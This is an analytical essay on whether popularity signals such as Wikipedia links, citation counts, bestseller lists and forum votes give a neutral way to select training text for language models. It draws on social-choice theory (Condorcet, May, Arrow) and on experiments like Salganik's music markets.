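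Wikipedia's source ratings became a political issue in 2025 and 2026. Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, accuses Wikipedia of relying on long-established news organisations and in effect blacklisting right-leaning ones. He writes for NewsBusters, which is run by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media.

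Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, makes a similar complaint. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), he says that the left has come to dominate the site, and that readers of a neutral article shouldn't be able to tell which side its writers take. Elon Musk, who has launched an AI-written competitor called Grokipedia, calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda".

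Wales rejects the claim that activists have taken over Wikipedia. When Reason magazine asked him about the article on Donald Trump, which critics consider hostile, he replied that a reader who comes away with a negative view of Trump should not blame Wikipedia. He thinks an article should follow its sources even when they are unflattering. Sanger objects to an earlier step, in which editors decide which sources an article may follow.

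Sanger then proposed a group of editors, WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, to press for broader sourcing and include views he thought Wikipedia had pushed out. According to OpIndia's *Wikipedia bans its co-founder from editing articles after his outspoken views* (2026), the proposal drew 396 comments from 113 editors in about five days. Editors rejected it, arguing that the group would lobby over policy instead of improving articles, and that like-minded people could use its tool for tracking discussions to find them and sway the outcome. They also objected to the group's interest in revisiting the rules on reliable sources and fringe views.

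On 22 June 2026 Wikipedia banned Sanger from editing. The administrator who closed the discussion cited his efforts to recruit supporters outside the site, concluded that he was not there to help build the encyclopaedia, and mentioned concerns about exposing anonymous editors. Sanger said that the people who judged him had selected themselves and that he had received no due process. OpIndia strongly takes his side, and has its own dispute with Wikipedia's source ratings because the site's editors consider it unreliable.

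Wikipedia's editors need some way to exclude publishers that invent stories, and if an organised group could overturn a rating by numbers alone, the ratings would measure who had recruited more people. But people who disagree with the existing editors have to persuade those same editors, and many critics will have left or never joined. A developer who uses Wikipedia's links accepts the current outcome of this dispute, and a classifier trained on them preserves that outcome even after editors change their minds. Weber and colleagues used links from a snapshot made no later than April 2023, so their classifier could not reflect later changes to the ratings.

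### What scholarly citations count

Researchers cite one another under looser rules than those for Wikipedia links. A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a given index that list it as a reference. A developer could filter papers by this count, for example by keeping every paper with at least 50 citations.

A paper's citation count depends heavily on its age and field. A paper from last year has had little time to collect citations, and biomedical researchers publish far more papers, with longer reference lists, than moral philosophers do. A single threshold would therefore fill the corpus with medical papers and leave out much of moral philosophy. The developer could compare each paper only with others from the same field and year, but would then have to decide which field each paper belongs to.

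Researchers may cite a paper to build on a result, use a method, describe the background or point out a mistake. In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) sorted the references in a set of physics papers by purpose. They judged a large share to be perfunctory, meaning the citing paper mentioned the work without really needing it. A smaller share disputed the cited work. Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, has a very high citation count partly because so many researchers cited it to reject it.

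Early success can also produce later success. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Recognition brings resources and attention, which lead to more recognition. This process is called cumulative advantage. Researchers find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper that already has many citations is easier to find and cite again.

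A simple model shows how strong this could be. Suppose two papers are equally good, and the chance that the next citation goes to paper A depends only on the citations so far:

P(A) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of citations that papers A and B already have. The first citation is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A has a two in three chance of getting the second. After 100 citations, every possible split, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely, so there is a 51% chance that one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. If a fair coin toss decided each citation, a gap that large would almost never occur.

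Real researchers also read papers and respond to their merits, so the model exaggerates the role of luck. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tried to isolate the effect of status. They looked at biomedical scientists who won a prestigious appointment and compared citations to their earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other scientists. The papers had not changed, so any increase would come from the author's new status. The increase they found was small and short-lived. It was larger where the quality of the paper was harder to judge, which may be common in writing about ethics and politics.

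### Citations and whether findings hold up

A high citation count does not certify that a paper's findings are sound. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used data from three projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general social science. Papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations, on average, than papers whose results held up. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only a small minority of later citations mentioned them. Interesting results attract citations, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may also accept weaker evidence for them.

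The three projects covered a limited number of papers, which were not a random sample of all science, so a few famous papers that failed to replicate could have a large effect on the average. A later and much larger study, *A Discipline-Wide Investigation of the Replicability of Psychology Papers Over the Past Two Decades* (Youyou, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), used a machine-learning model to estimate from each paper's text how likely it was to replicate. It found no relationship between these estimates and citation counts, a milder conclusion than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's. Its result depends on how well the model predicts replication, while theirs relied on actual replication attempts.

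The two studies disagree about whether highly cited papers are less reliable than others, but neither found that they are more reliable. The studies therefore don't support using citations to filter for sound findings in these fields.

### A useful source may be a poor example

Wikipedia's links are better evidence of factual reliability, since the editors' rules at least require it. The rules do not require a source to be fair or humane. Under the guideline on reliable sources, a source need not be neutral, because balance is expected of the article instead. An article on abortion might cite campaigners on both sides, attribute each view to the people who hold it, and explain how widely each is accepted. A developer who downloads the cited pages gets the campaigners' arguments without those attributions and explanations.

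Editors also cite some pages because they are objectionable. An article on American slavery may quote a pro-slavery speech to show what slaveholders argued. A letter in which someone forgives a friend may never support a claim in any encyclopaedia, however much a model could learn from it. A link from Wikipedia is reasonable evidence that an editor found a page useful for backing a claim, but the editor did not have to consider whether anyone should imitate the person who wrote it.

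## What does bestseller status say about a book?

Buying a book costs money, so a sale is usually a stronger sign of interest than a like or an upvote. A developer could therefore fill a corpus with books that reached a bestseller list. This is not an established practice, since the makers of the two best-known book corpora mostly took the books they could get and did not select by sales.

### Corpora built from available books

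Zhu, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Aligning Books and Movies*, built BookCorpus from 11,038 free books by unpublished authors, found on the web. They kept only books over 20,000 words because they thought shorter stories might be noisier. Few bestsellers would have qualified, since publishers rarely give them away. OpenAI later trained the first GPT model on BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, traced the books to Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and found thousands of duplicates.

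Books3, which Gururangan and colleagues used when they rebuilt GPT-3's filter, came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private site where people shared e-books. A book got into Books3 because someone had uploaded it to that site, regardless of how many copies it had sold. Sales may have had some indirect influence, since users were probably more likely to upload books that many people wanted.

A developer who wanted to select books by sales would probably start from a published bestseller list, because the lists are free and detailed sales data are expensive. The best-known list in the United States appears weekly in the *New York Times*.

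### How the Times compiles its list

Miller (2000), in *The Best-Seller List as Marketing Tool and Historical Fiction*, describes how the list worked at the time:

1. The Times sent a report sheet to nearly 4,000 bookshops and an undisclosed number of wholesalers. The sheet named the titles that the paper was tracking.
2. Each shop filled in how many copies of each title it had sold that week. It could add other strong sellers on a blank line.
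3. The Times weighted the figures to represent all outlets in the country, apparently to give more influence to independent shops.
4. It ranked the titles within categories, with advice and how-to books on a list of their own.

People in the book trade assumed write-in titles rarely counted for much, so a book needed a place on the report sheet. The Times did not explain how it chose titles for the sheet, but Miller thinks promotion must have influenced the choice. One marketing expert advised publishers to advertise in trade magazines well before publication so that the paper would notice a book. *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine with its own list, let shops name their bestsellers without a prepared sheet.

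List makers also decide which kinds of books to include. Miller found that they often left out cookbooks, textbooks and manuals, and tended to discount romance novels. In 1934 *Publishers' Weekly* excluded the *Fannie Farmer Cookbook* and the *Boy Scout Manual* from a list covering more than 50 years, reasoning that people used these books instead of reading them. The *Los Angeles Times* dropped paperbacks in 1988 and restored them in 1995. A developer who copies a list adopts a curator's decisions like these about what kind of book matters.

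The Times now draws on far more outlets. An *Esquire* article excerpted on the blog beSpacific quotes the paper as saying that it collects figures from "tens of thousands of storefronts" and online retailers for each week from Sunday to Saturday. It still keeps the shops' names secret to protect them from pressure and make the list harder to manipulate.

Authors have tried to manipulate the New York Times bestseller list. In an interview for *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers, explained that Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported to the Times. Susann, whose novel *Valley of the Dolls* came out in 1966, sent her readers to those shops and bought copies there herself. Later authors relied on bulk purchases. *The Discipline of Market Leaders* is a business book whose authors were found in 1995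 to have hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. That year the Times began printing a dagger beside titles with bulk sales.

A developer could leave out every book with a dagger, but the mark covers only the purchases the newspaper detects. McGrath says politicians may ask their campaign groups to buy copies, and ministers may ask their churches. Undetected organised buying is a particular problem for a corpus meant to teach a model about values, because some of these buyers want to promote a political or religious cause.

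Bestseller status also depends on how fast a book sells. A book usually needs between 1,000 and 100,000 sales in a week to reach the Times list, and a total that is enough in a quiet week may be too low in a busy one. A book that sells 500 copies a week for 20 years will sell 520,000 copies without making the list, while one that sells 20,000 copies in its first week and almost none afterwards may well make it. Miller notes that the Bible, the bestselling book of all time, never appears because the lists rarely count cumulative sales.

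### What the California court decided

William Peter Blatty, the author of *The Exorcist*, sued the Times after it left his novel *Legion* off the list. He claimed that *Legion* had sold enough copies to qualify and that the omission had reduced its sales and the value of its paperback and film rights.

In *Blatty v. New York Times Co*, the Times argued that it could not be liable because its bestseller list was not "of and concerning" Blatty (Mosk, 1986). Writers often describe this as the case in which the Times defended its list as editorial content and not an objective count, but the majority opinion contains no such argument.

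The Supreme Court of California agreed. It held that a claim based on a harmful falsehood must meet the same free-speech requirements as a defamation claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. For example, the statement must refer to the plaintiff, expressly or by clear implication. The list did not mention Blatty or *Legion*, and readers could not take it as an implied reference to them because the group in question was all books in print and their authors. The court relied mainly on California's constitution, which it considered more protective of the press than the federal one.

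The Times had printed a note saying that the rankings came from computer-processed sales figures from about 2,000 bookshops. Blatty took this as a promise of an objective and accurate count. In a footnote, Mosk read it as promising only a general ranking based on a sample of shops. The court did not decide whether the list was accurate, or whether the Times could rank books by its own taste.

Three of the seven judges agreed that Blatty should lose but thought the majority's rule went too far. Justice Grodin wrote that under this rule, Blatty could not sue for interference with his business even if the Times had found that his novel was the top seller and deliberately replaced it with a book of its own. Authors whose books the Times omits therefore have little chance of correcting the list through a California court, and a corpus based on the list would be missing the same books.

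### How the list affects sales

Blatty's complaint assumed that a place on the list sells books. This is hard to test because listed books already sell more than others. In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, Sorensen (2007) examined weekly sales of hardcover fiction and used two features of the Times list. The Times published each list some time after the sales it reported, and it sometimes accidentally left out books that had sold enough to qualify. Sorensen could therefore compare listed books with similar books that lacked the publicity.

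He found that appearing on the list increased sales modestly for the average book and much more for books by first-time authors. This makes sense if readers use the list to discover writers they have never heard of, since an established author's readers already know about the new book. If a debut novel stays on the list for several weeks, that may be partly because appearing there in the first week increased its sales.

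### Running the same market several times

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether the same books would succeed a second time. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of an online music market in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Each person could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

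The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", and people saw only the download counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between the worlds had to arise later.

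Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments of about 7,000 people each. According to their supplement, each of the eight worlds had about 700 participants and the independent condition had about 1,400. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people in the worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like a bestseller list.

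The team used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition as its quality. This is similar to Stoddard's definition for Reddit posts. To measure unpredictability, they took a song's share of downloads in each world, m₁ to m₈, and averaged the differences between all 28 pairs of worlds:

u = (|m₁ − m₂| + |m₁ − m₃| + … + |m₇ − m₈|) / 28

If a song gets 2% of the downloads in four worlds and 6% in the other four, its share differs by 4 percentage points in 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds and is the same in the rest. Its unpredictability is the average difference across all the pairs, (16 × 4) / 28, or about 2.3 points. A song with the same share in every world has an unpredictability of 0.

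In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular songs became less popular. The results also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so seeing other people's choices made success harder to predict. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A developer who kept the top ten songs would have included or dropped "Lockdown" depending on which world the data came from.

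The random assignment makes the comparison between conditions convincing. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker because the participants differed. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second, although the team doubts this had much effect. The second experiment also changed the order of the songs, so position bias could account for some of the increase.

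Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that their market was very different from a real one. They expect social influence to be far stronger where products also have marketing, reviews and media coverage. Participants could not discuss the songs and had only 48 to choose from, while book buyers have many thousands of books. But book buyers may know an author's earlier work, which would make success more predictable than it was for unknown bands.

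Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 new participants in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009). These participants differed considerably from the earlier ones in background and musical preferences, but the results were similar.

### When the ranking is false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested what happens when a ranking is wrong. They let a music market with 12,207 participants develop, then reversed the songs' apparent popularity in some of the worlds. The least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded, the second least the second most, and so on.

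For most songs the false popularity became real over time, as new participants chose songs they believed others had liked, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking also led to fewer downloads overall, which suggests that some people tried the songs at the top, disliked them and left.

Van de Rijt is more optimistic about such errors. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, he argues that even if many people follow the crowd, enough others may choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more visible, so more people choose it, and it eventually becomes the most popular. In both accounts, good work can recover if it has enough time. But a new book has very little time to recover on a weekly bestseller list, and shops may return unsold copies to the publisher before word of mouth can increase sales.

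### Buying, reading and approving

A book sale is weaker evidence of approval than a download was in the music experiments, because most people have read at most a few pages of a book when they buy it. Participants in the experiments could hear a song before deciding whether to download it. Listeners were much more likely to download songs with higher average ratings (r = 0.87), so downloads were a good guide to what they liked.

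Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and separated the choice to sample a song from the choice to download it. Other people's downloads influenced which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Buying a book is closer to sampling a song, because the buyer doesn't yet know what the book is like. If the result carries over to books, sales measure the choice that other people influence most.

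A purchase counts toward bestseller status even if the book disappoints the buyer. Suppose 50,000 people buy a celebrity's memoir, 10,000 finish it and 3,000 admire it. Another memoir sells 6,000 copies, and 5,000 of its buyers finish and admire it. The second book has more admirers, but only the first is likely to be a bestseller. The count also leaves out people who borrow the book from a library, and a person who buys ten copies as presents counts ten times.

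Some copies counted as sold may never reach a reader. Miller notes that the Times surveyed wholesalers as well as shops, so it could count the same copy twice, first when a wholesaler sold it to a shop and again when the shop sold it to a customer. Shops could also return unsold books, and returns of mass-market paperbacks could reach 40%.

Sales are still some evidence of a book's appeal. A publisher can pay for advertising and a prominent display, but people are unlikely to keep recommending a book that bored them. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018) notes that how useful any popularity ranking is depends on good items becoming popular early. A developer could rely less on early popularity by ignoring a book's first few months and counting its sales five or ten years later. By then the launch campaign is over and more of the buyers have heard about the book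 from someone who read it. Later sales would still favour books that schools assign and publishers keep in print, and the developer would need data that the weekly lists don't provide.

### More weight for famous books

A model learns about bestsellers even if its corpus contains none of them, because people review, quote and discuss them all over the web. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in missing names in passages from novels. The models did better with books whose passages appeared more often online. Selecting books by sales would therefore add more of the literature that the web already covers best.

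Two 2026 studies give some idea of the possible effects, although neither tested a bestseller filter. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used two OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens, then repeatedly asked the models which of two was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with the number of mentions, at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one.

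Those figures probably overstate the relationship. The team picked only the most and least mentioned items of each type, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the most mentioned items alone, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51. The team also didn't test whether changing the training text would change the judgments. Mentions correlated at 0.76 with the items' Wikipedia page views, so the models may have learned which things are famous from what people wrote about them, not only from how often their names appeared.

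Knowing that something is popular would do little harm if it did not affect a model's other answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer the same but changed the wrong answers, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Their headline result is that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time when every wrong answer was more popular than the correct one. In that version, however, any mistake is a choice of a more popular answer. Accuracy is a better test, because it should fall if popular wrong answers really attract the models:

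| Model | Random wrong answers | More popular wrong answers | Less popular wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The four smaller models did about as well or better with popular wrong answers. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name with no connection to the question may be easy to rule out. In another version, with one very popular wrong answer and two moderately popular ones, the same four models lost 3 to 6 points. The two commercial models, both from 2025, lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong answers were more popular. Popularity seems to mislead models, but how much depends on the model and the other answers available.

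If these results extend to books, a model trained on extra bestsellers might recommend a famous novel when a lesser-known one would suit the reader better. The studies tested facts and judgments of fame, so they cannot show whether the model would also absorb the bestsellers' values or style. A developer could limit the extra weight on bestsellers by including each book only once, however well it sold. A little-known memoir would probably add more new material to the training data than a bestseller of the same length.

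## Is crowd approval more neutral than a curator's judgment?

Votes, reactions, links, citations and sales all depend partly on things other than a text's merit. But curators make mistakes too, so a flawed crowd signal could still be the fairer way to choose. The three main arguments for using crowd signals are that a fixed rule prevents favouritism, that many judges cancel out one another's quirks, and that people can respect a fair procedure even when they dislike its result.

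### The case for the crowd

A curator's slight bias adds up over many decisions. Suppose a curator reads 200 essays about assisted dying, of which 100 support legalisation and 100 oppose it, and the two sets are equally good. The curator supports legalisation and finds the arguments for it a little easier to follow, so they accept 60 of the essays in favour and 40 of those against. The curator could defend every choice in good faith, and an outsider who checked any one of them would probably find nothing wrong.

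With a threshold filter, the developer doesn't judge individual essays, so their leanings can't bias those judgments. This works only if the developer fixes the rule before seeing what it selects. If they try thresholds of 3, 10 and 30, look at all three corpora and keep their favourite, their own opinion still influences the selection.

A curator's tastes are partly accidental. One curator may be bored by sermons, and another may overrate stories about the sea. Among thousands of readers, some will overrate sea stories and others will underrate them, so these quirks will partly cancel out. There is some experimental support for this. In a study described by Stoddard, Lerman and Hogg (2014) tested several ways of ordering news stories, and ordering by popularity was the best at directing readers' attention to high-quality ones. However, averaging removes only the quirks that differ from person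 to person. If most of the crowd is bored by sermons, a larger crowd will only give a more precise measure of that boredom.

The argument from procedure resembles the philosopher David Estlund's argument for democracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* summarises. Estlund grants that some people may make better political decisions than others, but he thinks nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone without a vote could therefore rightly object to being ruled by the supposed experts. Someone who disagrees with a curator could similarly ask why the curator's judgment should count for more than theirs.

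Crowd selection lacks some features that make elections fair, though. In an election, the voters are roughly the people who will live with the result, and they know what they are voting on. Reddit users who upvoted a link in 2015 didn't know they were choosing text for a language model, and most people who use such models never had a vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave the averaging argument a mathematical form. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is greater than 50%. Their votes are also independent, so whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

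For an odd number of voters n, the probability is:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 21.6% chance that all three are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

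Even voters who are barely better than a coin toss can do well if there are enough of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the smallest group whose majority is right more than 80% of the time:

| How often each voter is right | Voters needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17 |
| 55% | 71 |
| 51% | 1,771 |
| 50.5% | 7,083 |

A strong argument against relying on one curator is that a crowd of less accurate voters can be just as reliable. A majority vote of about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would match a curator who is right 90% of the time, and a popular post can easily attract that many votes.

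By the same formula, if each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the chance falls below 0.1%. A larger crowd is therefore more likely to be right only if its members do better than chance, vote independently and face a question with a correct answer.

Herding and position bias mean that votes on the same text are rarely independent. Suppose 101 voters fall into five camps of about 20, and everyone in a camp copies its leader, so there are effectively only five votes. If each leader is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, compared with 98% if all 101 people voted independently with the same accuracy.

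Secret voting would not solve the problem, because people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 80% of a site's articles have fair headlines, and each reader judges these articles correctly 60% of the time. The other 20% have misleading headlines, and each reader judges them correctly only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 readers would be right about 98% of the articles with fair headlines and 2% of the others, or 79% overall. A million readers would reach only 80%, because the majority would still be wrong about every article with a misleading headline.

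The philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that it is hard to assume both that votes are independent and that voters are competent. To treat votes as independent, one has to consider separately each set of evidence that voters share. But some of that evidence will mislead most people, and in those cases voters do worse than chance.

A crowd's competence also varies with the question. Reddit users are good judges of whether a joke amuses people like them, but they may be worse than chance at judging surprising medical claims, if false claims tend to be more surprising and surprise attracts upvotes. Citations, which reflect experts' attention, are not a safe guide either, since two studies of replication found no sign that highly cited papers were more reliable than others.

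The last condition is the hardest to meet for a corpus of exemplary writing. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. An article's description of a treaty is either accurate or not, but it is less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a letter of apology is a good example for others.

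People who doubt that moral facts exist independently of human beings can still use the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a moral standard that a society constructed would be enough, provided it existed before the vote. It considers ambiguity a more serious problem in politics, because voters in a presidential election may be deciding who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Upvotes are at least as ambiguous. One reader may mean that an essay is true, another that it is funny and a third that more people should see it, so the vote total doesn't measure any of these.

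Another defence of majority rule does not assume that a correct answer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the Rae-Taylor theorem, which assumes that every voter benefits equally when the outcome matches their vote. If each person is equally likely to prefer either option, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way. It also leaves the fewest voters disappointed. This is a good reason to let a forum's members decide what appears on their own front page, but a weaker reason to let them decide what a model learns, because the model may disappoint many people who never voted.

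### Three essays and a hundred readers

Even when everyone agrees on whose votes to count, they may disagree about how to count them. Suppose a rural forum has 100 members, 70 farmers (group A) and 30 conservationists (group B), who vote on three essays about land use:

| | Text X | Text Y | Text Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 up, 2 down | 25 up, 5 down | 40 up, 28 down |
| Group B | 2 up, 20 down | 12 up, 2 down | 10 up, 20 down |
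| Net score | **+40** | +30 | +2 |
| Total votes | 84 | 44 | **98** |
| Approval in group A | 97% | 83% | 59% |
| Approval in group B | 9% | 86% | 33% |
| Lower of the two approval rates | 9% | **83%** | 33% |

Text X has the highest net score, so it would win on karma. Text Z has the most total votes, a simple measure of engagement. Text Y does best if the developer ranks each text by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. This is a simple bridging rule, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. With a threshold of 3 net votes, the developer would keep X and Y and drop Z, which is one vote short.

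A developer could apply any of these rules without reading the essays, so all of them are item-neutral. But they produce three different winners from the same votes. X might be an attack on conservationists that farmers enjoyed, Y a fair-minded account of a dispute over a wetland, and Z a provocation that almost everyone felt they had to answer. By choosing a rule, the developer decides which kind of popularity to reward.

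The bridging rule has its own weaknesses. Y's approval rate in group B comes from just 14 votes, and an essay with a single upvote from each group would score 100%. The developer would have to set a minimum number of votes and decide which groups to compare. If they had divided the members by age instead of occupation, a different essay might have won.

The forum's membership matters as much as the rule. Suppose it had 30 farmers and 70 conservationists, and each group voted in the same proportions as before. X's net score would fall from +40 to about −17, Y's would rise slightly to about +32, and Z's would fall to about −18. With a threshold of 3, the developer would keep only Y. X, previously the most popular essay, would miss the threshold by about 20 points, although only the forum's membership had changed.

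### What May's theorem can settle

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains what each one requires, and most of the rules below that break them are its examples:

| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of votes | One that works only when voters broadly agree |
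| Anonymity | The result depends on how many people vote each way, not on who they are | Extra votes for some people |
| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, the result switches too | One option needs two thirds of the votes, and the other wins by default |
| Positive responsiveness | Gaining a vote never harms an option, and breaks a tie in its favour | Either option needs two thirds of the votes to win |

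To see why only majority rule is left, suppose 100 people all vote. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the vote splits 50–50 and everyone switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must too. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one person then switches sides, positive responsiveness means that the side with 51 votes wins, and it still wins if it gains more votes.

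May's neutrality concerns only how a rule treats the two options. The cyclists' forum could use a rule that is neutral in this sense and still produce a corpus with almost no essays against the congestion charge.

A threshold of 3 net votes isn't neutral even in May's sense. A developer using it would leave out a text with 50 votes for inclusion and 48 against, because the net score is 2. If every voter switched sides, the developer would still leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a bias can be reasonable, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A developer with far more text than they need also has a good reason to make exclusion the default, but that reason comes from the developer's circumstances, not the voters' preferences.

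May's theorem doesn't help a developer who has room for only one of the three essays. Majority rule, applied to one essay at a time, would include all of them, since X wins by 62 to 22, Y by 37 to 7 and Z by 50 to 48.

Theorists have extended May's conditions to three or more options, but different extensions lead to different rules. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) keeps versions of the conditions and arrives at plurality rule, under which everyone names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Another extension leads to a majority vote between each pair of options. Suppose 34% of readers rank three books in the order P, Q, R, another 33% rank them Q, R, P, and the other 33% R, Q, P. P wins under plurality rule, although 66% of readers put it last. Q wins under pairwise majority voting because it beats each of the other two books.

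Voting on pairs can also fail to produce a winner. If a third of readers prefer P to Q to R, a third prefer Q to R to P, and a third prefer R to P to Q, then two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this sort are unavoidable. With three or more options, no way of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

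- It works for any combination of rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles like the one above.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to upvotes, because they aren't rankings. The vote counts for two texts don't show how many people preferred one to the other, so a developer couldn't use them to hold a two-way vote. Adding up upvotes avoids cycles, but it treats every upvote as equal, whether the voter was deeply moved or mildly amused.

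A developer might also have good reason to reject anonymity. Suppose 18 farmers who liked X and 18 conservationists who disliked it had each voted the other way. X would still have 62 upvotes and 22 downvotes, so its net score would not change. But the lower of the two groups' approval rates would rise from 9% to 68%. Under anonymity, the developer has to ignore this difference, even though most of both groups would now like an essay that only one group liked before.

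Some voters may also have more at stake than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that a group maximises its members' total benefit by weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake. The farmers gave X a net 58 votes and the conservationists gave it a net −18. If X would harm the conservationists, and each of them had more than about 3.2 times as much at stake as each farmer, the weighted vote would go against including X. Karma doesn't record stakes, so the developer would have to estimate them.

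### Objections to the crowd

A developer who chooses a crowd usually knows roughly what it likes. A developer who wants a model to sympathise with farmers can take the most popular essays from a forum where most members are farmers, without judging any of the essays. This selection is still neutral between individual essays, but a developer with the opposite opinions would probably have picked a different forum.

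Gururangan and colleagues argue that filtering by popularity makes a corpus more uniform, because the selected text reflects who uses a few online forums and what tends to go viral. They cite research showing that viral material often provokes awe, anger or anxiety.

The developer's reasons for choosing Reddit don't change what the model learns. If they chose it because it was large and free, and had no interest in its users' politics, that could affect how much blame they deserve. But surveys of Reddit's users are public, so the developer could have foreseen the effect.

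Another objection is that a crowd can approve of something terrible. If slaveholders in 1850 had run an online forum, an essay defending slavery would have scored well. A curator from the same society might well have chosen the same essay. But a curator who disagreed with it could have included an abolitionist's reply, while a dissenting voter could have changed a text's score by only one point.

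Crowd voting can also shut out minorities. If members vote for what they agree with and against everything else, a group with 30% of the votes can lose every time and have none of its favourite essays in the corpus. The losers of an election can hope to win the next one, but in a forum like this with a stable membership, the same people lose each time, and a developer who trains a model on the results carries all of those losses into the training data.

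### Why some selections are still more neutral than others

Even if no selection method is neutral, as these objections may suggest, some can be more biased than others, just as a thermometer that is wrong by ten degrees is much less useful than one that is wrong by a tenth of a degree. The objections therefore don't justify using whichever method is most convenient.

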